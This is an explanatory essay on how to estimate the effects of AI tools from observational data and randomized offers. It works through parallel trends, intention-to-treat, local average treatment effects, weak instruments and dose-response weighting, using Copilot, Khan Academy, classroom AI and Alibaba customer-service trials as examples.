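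The way the model treats hours is a further worry. Heilman and colleagues first assumed that twice the hours bring twice the pull requests, but dropped this because output flattens as hours rise. Their final model multiplies output by the same factor for every extra hour, so going from 0 to 10 coding hours adds 23%, and so does going from 20 to 30. If output really flattens, the first ten hours must add much more than that. The data also include weeks with no coding, which can hardly contain any Copilot use because the study counts only use inside coding software. An engineer who spends one week in planning meetings and codes for ten hours the next will probably finish far more than 23% extra, and some of the surplus would appear in the model as an effect of Copilot. The step from zero to low use, which makes up more than half of the high-use coefficient, is the most exposed to this error.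 None of the seven tests changes how the model treats hours.

### Activity and output

Even if the 41% were exactly right, it would only measure proposed code changes, and people outside the company don't benefit from a change until it reaches them in working software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared these stages and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

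With a gap that wide, a large rise in pull requests is weak evidence of how much more finished software a company will ship. Other work may have been holding releases back, such as reviewing changes, testing them and deciding what is worth building. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that their count covers only part of productivity, and their finding about large pull requests suggests that engineers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But a pull request with seven files can be as useless to customers as one with a single file. Randomizing access to Copilot removes the selection, but this problem remains if the researchers still count pull requests.

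### Classrooms that change from year to year

Comparing a student with themselves has the same problem as comparing an engineer's weeks, because a student may practise more in the year they hire a tutor or start to care about mathematics. Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, avoided using each student's own practice time for this reason. They studied Khan Academy, a website where students practise mathematics skill by skill, as it was before generative AI. According to On EdTech's *Interesting reads this week* (2026), their data covered 214,000 students, 11,000 teachers and 1,000 schools over three years.

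In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, Yamkovenko defines a student's dose as the average practice time of their classmates (the other 29 in a class of 30), so a student's own burst of enthusiasm doesn't change their dose. Student fixed effects remove lasting differences in ability and motivation, and teacher fixed effects remove lasting differences in teaching. The estimate then comes mostly from comparing years when a teacher's classes practised more with years when they practised less, and from students who move between classes with different practice habits.

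Classes that practised for 6.6 hours a year gained 0.031 SD in mathematics compared with no practice, or 0.0047 SD per hour. For a median student, 0.031 SD is a rise of about one percentile. Gains rose roughly linearly with practice time, and Eames and colleagues project a gain of 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week. In Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills*, Brunskill said she had expected students to need a minimum amount of practice before they benefited. She also noted that the data stop at about 30 hours a year, so they cannot show what would happen if the software replaced ordinary lessons.

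Grimaldi's *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, a summary on Khan Academy's own site, puts the result at 0.09 to 0.18 SD for an extra 30 minutes a week or 60 extra skills a year. The range mixes two kinds of dose. The figure based on time is safer because time measures how much a student used the software. The number of skills mastered partly measures how much the student learned, since students who learn fast master more skills.

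The remaining threat is a change in the school or the teaching that comes in the same year as more practice. Eames and colleagues checked for this in three ways. Practice time did not predict reading scores, which is evidence against a general improvement in teaching. Teachers in the same school tended to change their use together, which suggests that school policy drives the changes rather than individual effort. Averaging practice over the whole school gave essentially the same result, so the luck of getting a keen class probably doesn't explain it.

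These checks are good, but they don't rule out one plausible explanation. A school that decides to take mathematics more seriously might promote Khan Academy, hire a mathematics coach and lengthen the lessons, all in the same year. Reading scores wouldn't move, every mathematics teacher's use would rise together, and a school-wide average would reflect all three changes. Outsiders can't easily look for such cases because, although the code is public, *Replication Package for "Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World"* (2025) describes the data as proprietary. Two of the five co-authors work at Khan Academy and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board.

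### What parallel trends can and cannot identify

Even if schools changed only their practice time, the slope could still mislead if some classes get more from each hour than others. *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low's (2026) report on a trial of Khan Academy with an AI tutor, cites Eames and colleagues' finding that the return rises from 0.0047 to 0.0086 SD per hour in classrooms that convert practice efficiently into mastered skills. Yamkovenko lists a teacher's belief in the software among the harmless reasons for changing how much a class practises, but if that belief comes from seeing the software work well in the teacher's own class, the change reflects selection on gains.

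Callaway and colleagues worked out what comparisons over time can establish in such a case. They start from a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in a group that received some dose and subtracts the change in a group that received none. Write ΔY for the change in a class's score from the year before the software to the year after. Under the ordinary assumption of parallel trends, that all classes would on average have changed alike without the software,

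E[ΔY | D = d] − E[ΔY | D = 0] = E[Y(d) − Y(0) | D = d]

The right-hand side is the effect of dose d on the classes that chose dose d. A researcher can work this out for every dose in the data and join the results into a curve, but each point comes from a different group of classes.

Suppose efficient classes gain 0.009 SD per hour and choose 18 hours a year, while the others gain 0.003 SD per hour and choose 6. Without the software, all classes would have changed by the same amount. The subtraction correctly gives gains of 0.162 SD for the efficient classes and 0.018 SD for the others. The difference is 0.144 SD over 12 hours, or 0.012 SD per hour, which is more than an hour adds in any class. The efficient classes' extra 12 hours account for 0.108 SD of this difference, and the other 0.036 SD is how much more they would have gained than the rest if everyone had practised for 6 hours. If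 there are equal numbers of both kinds of class, setting everyone to 18 hours instead of 6 would add only 0.006 SD per hour on average.

To read the slope as causal, a researcher needs what Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends. For every dose d, the average change among classes that chose d must equal the average change that all classes would have had at d. This allows some selection into doses, as long as it averages out, but it rules out the pattern in the example. Under this stronger assumption, the left-hand side of the equation above gives the average effect of dose d across all classes. The calculation is the same as before, so whose effect it measures depends on the assumption. Scores from before the software arrived can't help a researcher choose between the two readings.

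Most researchers fit one slope to all the data instead of subtracting dose by dose. Callaway and colleagues show that this slope usually gives most weight to doses near the average and little to the extremes. Khan Academy use averaged around six hours a year, so a single slope would mainly describe classes near that level. The projection to 30 minutes a week, about 18 hours over a school year, depends on the curve staying straight and on the heavier-use classes being no more responsive than the rest.

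As a compromise, Callaway and colleagues also suggest assuming no selection on gains only among people who chose similar doses. In the Copilot data, this would mean trusting the comparison between moderate and high use more than the one between zero and high use. The coefficients for moderate and high use are 0.332 and 0.340, so high-use weeks had less than 1% more pull requests than moderate-use weeks. Under this assumption, getting moderate users to use Copilot more would barely increase their pull requests.

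The jump from zero use to moderate use is much larger, but selection on gains is also most likely here. Engineers know what work each week involves and may use Copilot when they expect it to help. The gain of about 40% could then be a true effect for the weeks when they used it, but far larger than the gain they would get from using it in the weeks when they currently don't.

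## What does a randomized offer of AI tell us when not everyone uses it?

In 2025, Heilman and colleagues ruled out an experiment because Copilot was already widely used at Microsoft. In September 2022, when Copilot was still little known, Microsoft offered it to a random half of 1,746 developers and withheld it from the rest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trial together with one at the consulting firm Accenture and one at an unnamed manufacturer. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks.

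### The effect of the offer

The simplest analysis ignores who used the tool. Write Z = 1 for people who got the offer and Z = 0 for the control group. The intention-to-treat effect (ITT) is the average effect of the offer, whatever people then do with it:

ITT = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Selection can't bias this difference, because nobody chose their group. It is also the right quantity for some decisions. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that a college can permit AI but cannot force students to use it. However, the ITT depends on take-up as well as on the tool's effect. If only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot use it, Copilot has to double their output to raise the group's average by 8.5%.

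A manager who wants to know what the tool does for its users may be tempted to leave non-users out of the analysis. Suppose a college offers an AI tutor to a random half of its students. Of the students offered the tutor, 60% use it, and 10% of the control group use it without an offer. Suppose also that using the tutor would raise any student's test score by 4 points.

| | Share of students | Score without tutor | Score with tutor |
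|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only if offered | 50% | 60 | 64 |
| Use it either way | 10% | 66 | 70 |
| Never use it | 40% | 50 | 54 |

Students offered the tutor average 59 and the control group averages 57, so the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is 2 points. If the analyst drops the non-users from the offer group, the remaining students average 65, 8 points above the control group. Comparing all users with all non-users, whatever their assignment, gives a difference of almost 12 points. The last two comparisons put too many of the weakest students in the group without the tutor. Bowden, Bornkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework*, warn that analyses like these bring confounding back into a randomized trial.

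### From the offer to the effect of use

The standard names for these groups come from *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993). Compliers use the system only if they are offered it. Always-takers use it with or without the offer, and never-takers don't use it in either case. Defiers use it only if they are not offered it.

The analyst can't always tell which group a student belongs to, because a student who has the offer and uses the tutor may be a complier or an always-taker. But the lottery gives both halves of the college the same mix, so if there are no defiers, the analyst can work out each group's share. The 10% of the control group who used the tutor are always-takers, the 40% of the offer group who didn't use it are never-takers, and the remaining 50% are compliers.

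Always-takers and never-takers do the same thing with or without the offer, so their scores cancel when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

ITT = 0.5 × (64 − 60) + 0.1 × (70 − 70) + 0.4 × (50 − 50) = 2

The whole ITT comes from the compliers, and it is half the size of their gain because they make up half of the students. Dividing by their share gives the gain itself. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved the general result, in which the offer serves as the instrument. They called the quantity the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect of use among compliers:

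LATE = ITT ÷ (share of users with the offer − share of users without it)

For the college, this is 2 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 4 points. Researchers usually compute it with two-stage least squares, a regression method that gives the same ratio in this simple case and can also adjust for other recorded traits.

The trial gives no information about the tutor's effect on the other half of the college. Suppose the tutor would confuse never-takers and lower their scores by 4 points. Never-takers don't use the tutor in either group, so every score in the trial would stay the same and the LATE would still be 4. But if always-takers gain 4 points, making everyone use the tutor would raise the college's average score by only 0.8 points compared with having no tutor. When the control group can't use the system, there are no always-takers, and the LATE is the average effect on everyone who used it.

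### An offer that does more than change use

Always-takers and never-takers cancel out only under the exclusion restriction, which requires the offer to affect the outcome only through use. Imbens and Angrist point out that randomizing the offer does not guarantee this. Students who win access to a tutor might feel favoured and study harder, even if they never open it. If that added half a point to everyone in the offer group, the ITT would be 2.5 and the calculated LATE would be 5. The half-point error doubles because the analyst divides the ITT by the share of compliers, which is 0.5. If only 10% of students were compliers, the error in the LATE would be 5 points.

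In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technology, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. For each session, the researchers randomly chose which of two rooms would allow AI. The computers in that room had ChatGPT open, and about two-thirds of the students used it, compared with almost none in the other room. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students in the AI rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control average of 56% (the ITT). The estimated effect on students who used AI because their room allowed it (the LATE) was 10.4 points. A week later, the ITT was 3.9 points and the LATE was 5.5, and both 95% confidence intervals just included zero.

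Since hardly anyone in the control group used AI, the LATE here is the effect on the students who chose to use it. These students tended to already use AI often for coursework, and their grades were not noticeably different from other students'. The experiment also fixed study time instead of adjusting for it afterwards, which avoids the bias that coding hours can introduce in the Copilot data. But Contractor and Reyes caution that many students probably use AI to spend less time on their work, and a fixed session leaves that effect out.

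The exclusion restriction may not hold for the first test. The share of students who admitted breaking the test rules was 9.6 percentage points higher in the AI rooms. A student who looked up answers would have scored higher because of the access, but not because they learned anything with AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the ITT. When they leave out the students who admitted it, the ITT falls from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD, although this again selects students by what they did after the lottery. Rule-breaking is less of a concern on the test a week later, where neither the proctors nor the students reported any.

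Contractor and Reyes also sorted the students who used AI by how they had used it. A week later, students who had used AI mainly for explanations scored 0.24 SD above the control group, and those who had let it do the work scored 0.24 SD below. Both results compare self-selected users with a whole control group, like the comparison that gave 8 points instead of 4 in the college. Only about six students had let AI do the work, and Contractor and Reyes call the results descriptive.

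### Control groups with their own chatbots

Researchers who withhold an AI tool from a control group can rarely stop its members from using another one. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina replied to an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. About half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant on the page, and 84% of them used it. The researchers told everyone not to seek outside help, but they estimate that 13% of the control group used AI anyway.

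They reached this figure by recording who left the page and saving each draft every minute. They found direct signs of AI use, such as emojis or fragments of a chatbot conversation, in 6% of the control group. Another 7% left the page and had an answer that suddenly grew by more than 75 words. A quarter of the people known to have used the assistant never had a jump that large, so the method probably missed some AI users in the control group too. It may also have wrongly flagged people who drafted their answers elsewhere.

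An analyst who misses the control group's use of AI divides by too large a number. If the college assumed that nobody in its control group had the tutor, it would get 2 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3 points instead of 4. The divisor also matters for the results from Argentina. The ITT was 1.24 SD for people with less education and 0.83 SD for people with more. Both are measured against the spread of scores among less educated people in the control group. Cruces and colleagues were interested in access and do not report a LATE, but dividing by their estimated differences in use, 70 and 71 percentage points, gives 1.77 and 1.17 SD.

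Ignoring control-group use would lower these figures to 1.53 and 0.97 SD. If instead all of the 31% of the control group who left the page at some point used AI, and that share was the same at both levels of education, the LATEs would be about 2.5 and 1.5 SD. The less educated group gains more under each of these assumptions, so the main conclusion is much more secure than the size of either effect.

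People may also use a different chatbot from the one on offer. Suppose half of the college's compliers would use ChatGPT if they didn't get the tutor, and ChatGPT helps them just as much. The offer then doesn't benefit that half, so the ITT falls to 1 point, and dividing by the 50-percentage-point change in tutor use gives 2 points. This is a correct estimate of what compliers gain by using the tutor instead of whatever they would otherwise use, but only half of what they gain from the tutor compared with no AI. As more people have their own chatbots, trials of new systems will increasingly compare one AI with another.

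### Spillovers and defiers

The calculation also assumes that an offer to one person does not affect anyone else's outcome, which is doubtful among colleagues. A developer with Copilot may pass on useful code to someone in the control group, which makes the ITT too small. They may also send colleagues in the control group more code to review, which leaves those colleagues less time for their own work and makes the ITT too large. Microsoft assigned 1,130 of its developers by team, which keeps much of this spillover within one group, but it assigned the other 616 individually.

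Defiers seem unlikely when the control group has no access, but they are easier to imagine with general chatbots. A developer might use one in private but give it up once a manager starts promoting and monitoring it. Suppose 55% of staff are compliers who gain 4 points from AI, and 5% are defiers who would gain 10. The offer leads the compliers to use AI and the defiers not to, so the ITT is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 points. Use rises by 50 percentage points, and dividing the ITT by that rise gives 3.4 points, which is not the average effect for either group.

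Imbens and Angrist give an example in which defiers are much more likely. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and chance decides which official each applicant sees. One official accepts more people overall, but if the two officials use different criteria, the stricter one will accept some applicants whom the other would reject. The same problem would arise if a researcher used random assignment to a strict or a permissive teacher as an instrument for students' AI use. The permissive teacher might allow AI for essays but not for coding, while the strict one might allow it for coding but not for essays.

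### When few people take up the offer

Microsoft made its offer in a single email. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5% within two weeks, but in April the company gave the control group access early because developers were asking for it. Cui and colleagues' estimates imply that use in the two groups differed by only about 18 percentage points on average over the 29 weeks before the control group got access. The ITT was 3.9% more pull requests, and dividing it by that difference gives a LATE of 22.2%. Accenture also provided a training session and asked managers to encourage adoption, and over 60% of developers with the offer took it up. The ITT there was 9.4% and the LATE was 18.7%.

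For the two companies combined, the ITT is 4.7% more pull requests, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3% fewer to 11.6% more. The interval for the pooled LATE is wider, from 8% fewer to 48% more, because dividing by a small change in use magnifies chance differences between the groups along with the effect. Economists call an offer that barely changes use a weak instrument. John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker showed in 1995 that a weak instrument can also pull the estimate towards the biased comparison of users with non-users, even in very large samples.

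The Copilot offer became a weaker instrument as more of the control group adopted the tool. By January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's offer group and 64.0% of its control group had adopted it. Cui and colleagues therefore gave more weight to weeks in which adoption differed more between the groups. They also added data from the manufacturer, which invited 3,054 developers in random order over about six weeks. Their main result is a local average treatment effect (LATE) of 26.1% more pull requests, with an interval from about 6% to 46%.

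This is reasonable evidence that Copilot raised the number of pull requests among compliers, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. The incomplete data from that trial give an estimate of 39% fewer pull requests, again with a very wide margin of error, and including them lowers the pooled LATE to 21%. Cui and colleagues also counted developers as users from the first time they tried Copilot, even if they later stopped. The Copilot of 2022 and 2023 mainly completed code as people typed, so the result is weak evidence about agents that write whole programs.

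Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without using the lottery, by comparing how developers' output changed when they adopted Copilot. They found 7.6% more pull requests at Microsoft, where the LATE from the lottery was 27.4%, and 52.7% more at Accenture, where it was 17.9%. Selection may therefore have hidden part of the benefit at Microsoft and exaggerated it at Accenture. But the estimates are too noisy to be sure, and the two methods average over somewhat different people.

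| Trial | Outcome | Difference in use | ITT | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft, first 29 weeks | Pull requests | 18 points | +3.9% | +22.2% |
| Cui and colleagues, Accenture, first 21 weeks | Pull requests | 50 points | +9.4% | +18.7% |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | Test score | 66 points | +7.2 points | +10.4 points |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | Test score | 66 points | +3.9 points | +5.5 points |
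| Cruces and colleagues, less education | Task score | 70 points | +1.24 SD | +1.77 SD |
| Cruces and colleagues, more education | Task score | 71 points | +0.83 SD | +1.17 SD |

### Is the effect on compliers worth knowing?

The compliers at Microsoft were developers whom an email could persuade to use Copilot. Cui and colleagues suggest that they may have gained more than the average developer would, if those with the most to gain responded fastest. They may also have gained less, if the people who answer such emails write little code. In an online appendix, Cui and colleagues add that developers at Accenture may have adopted Copilot mainly to satisfy their managers. If so, more of the compliers there would have expected little benefit. The LATE could then differ between the two companies because they promoted Copilot differently, even if it had the same effect on each kind of developer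 at both.

The economist Angus Deaton objected to the LATE on these grounds in 2010. He argued that researchers who settle for it let the instrument determine which question they answer, then claim it was the question they had in mind all along. James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa argued that researchers should start from the policy decision and model how people choose. They also showed that when people have several alternatives, the estimate from a simple instrument combines people who switch from different ones. This happens with an offer of Copilot if some compliers would otherwise use ChatGPT and others would use nothing.

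Guido Imbens replied in the paper *Better LATE Than Nothing*. He agreed that compliers are seldom the group a researcher would have picked. But a trial contains no data on how the treatment would affect never-takers, so any estimate for the whole population requires assumptions about them. He preferred to report what the data can support and keep the extrapolation separate, so that readers can judge it.

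Imbens seems right about what a trial can establish, but Deaton's criticism still applies when people use a LATE to answer a different question. Cui and colleagues suggest that, because adoption is rising quickly, the LATE may guide managers better than an ITT from the early months. Higher adoption will make the early ITT out of date, but many of the new users will be people who turned down the offer during the trial, and the LATE doesn't include their gains. A manager who expects another 26% from them assumes that they will benefit as much as the developers who signed up first.

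## What does "the effect per hour" mean when people choose their hours?

Cui and colleagues counted a developer as a Copilot user whether they tried it once or kept it running all day. The LATE treats use as either yes or no, but people use AI systems in varying amounts, and a school or employer often wants to know what more use would add.

In the school with the AI tutor, half the students with the offer choose 20 hours and half choose 5. The offer therefore raises average use from 0 to 12.5 hours, and it raises the average gain from 7 points to 8.25. Dividing one rise by the other gives

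(8.25 − 7) ÷ (12.5 − 0) = 0.1 point per hour

This is the tutor's true effect, free of selection bias because the division compares whole randomized groups. But the example is simple because every hour adds 0.1 point for every student. If some hours help more than others, or help some students more, the division gives a weighted average, and its meaning depends on which hours and students get the most weight.

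### The average causal response

Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, worked out what this average is. Researchers had usually assumed that each unit of a treatment has the same effect on everyone. Girard and Guyonvarch (2024), in *Bridging Methodologies*, describe Angrist and Imbens as asking whether the estimate still means anything if that assumption is false.

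It does, under conditions like those for the LATE. The offer must be as good as random, it must affect the outcome only through the dose, and it must not lower anyone's dose. Say that the offer moves a student across hour j if the student would use the tutor for at least j hours with the offer and for fewer than j without it. Then

estimate = w₁ × (effect of hour 1) + w₂ × (effect of hour 2) + …

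effect of hour j = E[Y(j) − Y(j − 1) | the offer moves the student across hour j]

wⱼ = share of students moved across hour j ÷ the sum of these shares over all hours

The weights are never negative and add up to one. The weighted average is called the average causal response, as in the title of the 1995 working-paper version, *Average Causal Response with Variable Treatment Intensity*.

| | Students moved across each hour | Weight of each hour | Total weight |
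|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 1 to 5 | 100% | 8% | 40% |
| Hours 6 to 20 | 50% (keen users only) | 4% | 60% |

Suppose an hour adds 0.2 point for keen users and 0.05 for light users. With the offer, keen users gain 14 points and light users 4.25, an average of 9.125. The estimate is 2.125 ÷ 12.5 = 0.17 point per hour. This is higher than the average student's 0.125 point per hour because keen users account for 20 of every 25 extra hours, so their effect gets 80% of the weight.

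The average effect per hour of the tutoring that the offer produced is correctly given as 0.17 point, but that average is a poor guide to other decisions. If the head teacher got light users up from 5 hours to 20, they would gain another 0.75 point each, while multiplying the extra 15 hours by 0.17 would give 2.55.

### One number for many curves

The estimate also cannot show where a curve bends. Suppose an hour has the same effect on every student, but early and late hours differ. Each of these three tutors would give the school an estimate of 0.1 point per hour:

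| Points per hour, hours 1 to 5 | Points per hour, hours 6 to 20 | Effect on keen users | Effect on light users | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.167 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

Students using the tutor in the second row could stop after 5 hours and lose nothing. With the tutor in the third row, light users are wasting their time unless they do more. The trial's average gain and average hours are the same in all three cases. The analyst can see what keen users scored with the tutor, but not what they would have scored without it.

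Angrist and Imbens applied their result to years of schooling. American laws typically required children to start school in the autumn of the year they turned six and let them leave at sixteen. Children born early in the year were older when they started, so they could leave with less schooling. In the 1970 census, men born from January to March had 0.176 fewer years of schooling than men born from October to December, and earned about 0.9% less. Dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap gives a return of 5.3% per year of school. But the laws mainly affected teenagers who wanted to leave school, so this figure should mostly reflect the return to their last years of high school, and it is weak evidence about the return to a year of university.

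Existing AI use has a similar effect. If every student in the school already spent 5 hours with a free chatbot that worked as well as the tutor, the offer would raise only keen users' hours, from 5 to 20. The estimate would then leave out the effect of the first 5 hours, however large it is.

Researchers can at least report which hours their estimate covers. The share of people the offer moved from below j hours to j or more is the share of the offer group who reached j hours minus the share of the control group who did. Researchers can chart this difference for each j using only the usage logs.

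### Cutting hours into "used" and "did not use"

Many researchers turn a graded dose back into a yes-or-no variable by choosing a cut-off. Suppose the school counts students as users only if they did at least 10 hours, and each hour again adds 0.1 point for everyone. Half the students with the offer qualify, so the estimated effect of being a user is 1.25 ÷ 0.5 = 2.5 points. The true effect of the keen users' 20 hours is 2 points. The estimate is half a point too high because it includes what light users gained from their 5 hours.

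When the control group has no access, the general form is

estimate = effect on people above the cut-off + (share below ÷ share above) × effect on people below

Here "effect" means the average effect of whatever dose each person took. The second term disappears only if use below the cut-off does not affect outcomes. If it does affect them, the exclusion restriction fails, because the offer changes outcomes without changing anyone's recorded status from non-user to user.

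*How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. At an American business school, 759 students each prepared for two of ten class sessions, chosen at random, by debating the case aloud with an AI system that took the opposite side. In most sections, teaching assistants recorded how often each student volunteered a comment in class. Students averaged 0.73 comments per session.

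Over 92% of assigned students held at least one conversation in every session, but Wang and colleagues counted a conversation as use only if it lasted ten minutes. Between 38% and 67% of assigned students managed that. Being assigned a second conversation raised comments by 0.112 per session over the rest of the course, whatever students did with the assignment. The estimated effect of use depends heavily on the cut-off:

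| Shortest conversation that counts as use | Rise in use due to the second assignment | Estimated effect of use on comments per session |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92 points | 0.122 |
| 6 minutes | 85 points | 0.134 |
| 8 minutes | 69 points | 0.169 |
| 10 minutes | 53 points | 0.227 |

The estimate in the last column rises mainly because the researchers divide the same effect by a smaller number. All four rows use the same students, assignments and comments, so the column is not a dose-response curve in which longer conversations do more good, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

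If conversations under ten minutes do nothing, 0.227 is about right. If a four-minute conversation works as well as a longer one, the effect is close to 0.122. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shorter conversations may violate the exclusion restriction, and they tried different cut-offs partly for that reason. The choice of cut-off changes the size of the effect, but the effect is statistically significant at every cut-off, so the conclusion that the second assignment helped still holds.

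Minutes would be a better measure of dose. Conversations averaged 11.3 minutes and about 96% of assignments led to one, so an assignment produced roughly 10.8 minutes of debate on average. The effect is then about 0.01 comments per session for each minute. Conversations longer than ten minutes averaged 14.4 minutes, so if every minute had the same effect, they would add about 0.15 comments per session, a third less than the published 0.227.

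A yes-or-no label can also combine different kinds of use. *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* (2026) examines the case where researchers sort many treatments into two groups. Under its assumptions, the estimate averages the effects of each switch people make from one group to the other, weighted by how many people make it. An estimated effect of "using AI" might therefore combine the effect on students who replaced a textbook with a chatbot's explanations and the effect on students who replaced their own effort with a chatbot's answers.

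### A quarter of the way to full use

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the dose on a graded scale. In early 2024, the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents and gave them access to an AI assistant for four weeks. During each text chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion as it was, edit it or ignore it. The dose is the share of an agent's chats on a given day in which the agent used a suggestion.

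This share was 28.7% on the average agent's day. After adjustments for agent and date, access raised it by 25.4 percentage points. Access also cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%, or nearly 3 seconds from an average of 36. The instrumental estimate is a 27.6% cut "per unit" of use. Customers' ratings, on a 1-to-5 scale, rose by 0.042 with access and by 0.184 per unit of use. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

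One unit is the difference between using AI in no chats and using it in all of them. Only 6.2% of agents used a suggestion in every chat, and 17.9% never used one. By these figures, access moved about 82% of agents across the first percentage point of use but only 6% across the last, so the first point gets around thirteen times as much weight as the last. The 27.6% is therefore an average effect, mostly from low and moderate use, extrapolated in a straight line to full use. It is safer to say that ten more percentage points of use cut the time by about 3%, averaged over the range of use that agents covered.

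Even that may not hold for chats where agents currently ignore the assistant. Agents used suggestions somewhat more often when the AI's diagnosis matched the problem they eventually recorded, so the chats where they ignored it probably contain more bad suggestions. Ni and colleagues say they cannot identify the best level of use because agents chose when to use the assistant.

The results for ratings are less secure than those for identification times. To check whether access had an effect without use, Ni and colleagues looked at agents who had access to the suggestions but never used them. These agents' identification times hardly changed, which supports the exclusion restriction for speed. Their ratings rose by 0.039, almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access. That rise is not statistically significant, but the test gives little reassurance because it can't rule out an effect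 of this size. If access alone raised every agent's ratings by 0.039, almost none of the gain came from the suggestions.

Ni and colleagues also report that the effect differed greatly depending on agents' ratings in the month before the trial. Per unit of use, ratings rose by 2.14 in the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 1.51 in the highest. The lowest fifth used AI in 39% of chats and the highest in 18%, so an hour of work by a low-rated agent would count about twice as much in an overall average.

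But these contrasts need caution, because some agents land at the bottom of a ranking through bad luck and recover the next month with or without AI, just as some lucky agents at the top slip back. The published model removes each agent's own average and the day-to-day changes common to all agents, but neither adjustment corrects for these reversals. Agents with access in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80 from one month to the next, and the model's estimate of the effect of access is 0.81. Comparing them only with control agents in the same fifth would show how much of the rise was recovery.

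### When the naive slope is too low

In the school, selection on motivation makes the observed slope too steep. A trial in Sierra Leone shows the opposite pattern. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, built a system that predicts how much of each medicine a clinic or hospital will need and recommends how to divide the national stock. In 2023 the government used it in 5 of 16 districts, chosen at random. Local managers could override the recommendations, so the dose is how closely the actual allocation followed them. It averaged between 0.89 and 1 in the five districts.

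A plain regression of medicine consumption on this dose gives a slope of 0.075 SD. Using the random selection of districts as an instrument gives 0.115 SD. The gap has several possible explanations.

Managers may have overridden the system where it was wrong. Chung and colleagues mention that planners changed allocations when the data were out of date or when they wanted a larger reserve. If those changes were good, clinics with low adherence also got the medicines they needed, and the plain regression would understate the system's effect.

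Errors in measuring the dose are another possible explanation. The researchers reconstructed adherence from pharmacists' documents and invoices. Random errors in the dose flatten the slope of a simple regression because they spread the data along the dose axis without changing the outcomes, but they largely cancel out when an analyst compares group averages. AI studies that ask people to recall how many hours they used a chatbot can have the same problem, so the observed slope can be too flat even when keen people use the chatbot more.

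Delivery problems cannot explain the gap. Two of the districts had logistical trouble and followed the recommendations less closely, but late deliveries would also have lowered consumption, which would make the plain slope steeper, not flatter.

Chance alone may explain the gap of 0.040 between the two estimates. Under a rule from the statistician James Durbin, which Angrist and Imbens describe, the variance of the gap equals the difference between the two estimates' variances if the plain regression is unbiased. The estimates have standard errors of 0.023 and 0.038, so the gap has a standard error of about 0.030. The gap is then about 1.3 standard errors, which is unremarkable. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the government randomized 16 districts, not the 1,058 clinics and hospitals in the analysis.

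Selecting districts raised adherence by 0.887, where 1 would be a change from none to full, so the estimate needs much less extrapolation than Alibaba's. Dividing by 0.887 should also raise the effect by only about an eighth. Chung and colleagues nevertheless report a 37% rise in consumption among compliers, compared with 19% in their main analysis. The underlying estimates are nearly identical, at 0.115 and 0.116 SD, so the difference between the percentages must come mainly from how the researchers converted SDs into percentages. It is not evidence that following the recommendations more closely would double the benefit.

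### More than one offer

A second kind of offer can show the effect over a different range of hours. Suppose the school gives some students access to the tutor and gives others access plus a weekly slot in the timetable. The slot raises light users from 5 hours to 15 and leaves keen users at 20, so average use rises by 5 hours. If an hour adds 0.05 point for light users and 0.2 for keen users, the average gain rises by 0.25 point. That is 0.05 point per added hour, which is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the slot.

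This differs from the 0.17 from access alone because the two offers changed different students' hours. Every student's curve is a straight line, so the difference is not evidence that the tutor's benefits diminish with more hours. Comparing several offers reveals a bend only if they change the hours of similar people, or if the effect is the same for everyone.

Wang and colleagues had something like two offers, because chance decided when each student received a first and a second assignment. With the ten-minute cut-off, the first use changed later comments by −0.059 per session and the second added 0.227, so the curve appears to dip before it rises. The increase of about 31% in comments that they headline as the result of two uses is the extra effect of the second use alone. Both uses together add 0.168 comments per session, or 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.44.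 The data are therefore consistent with two conversations having no benefit over none.

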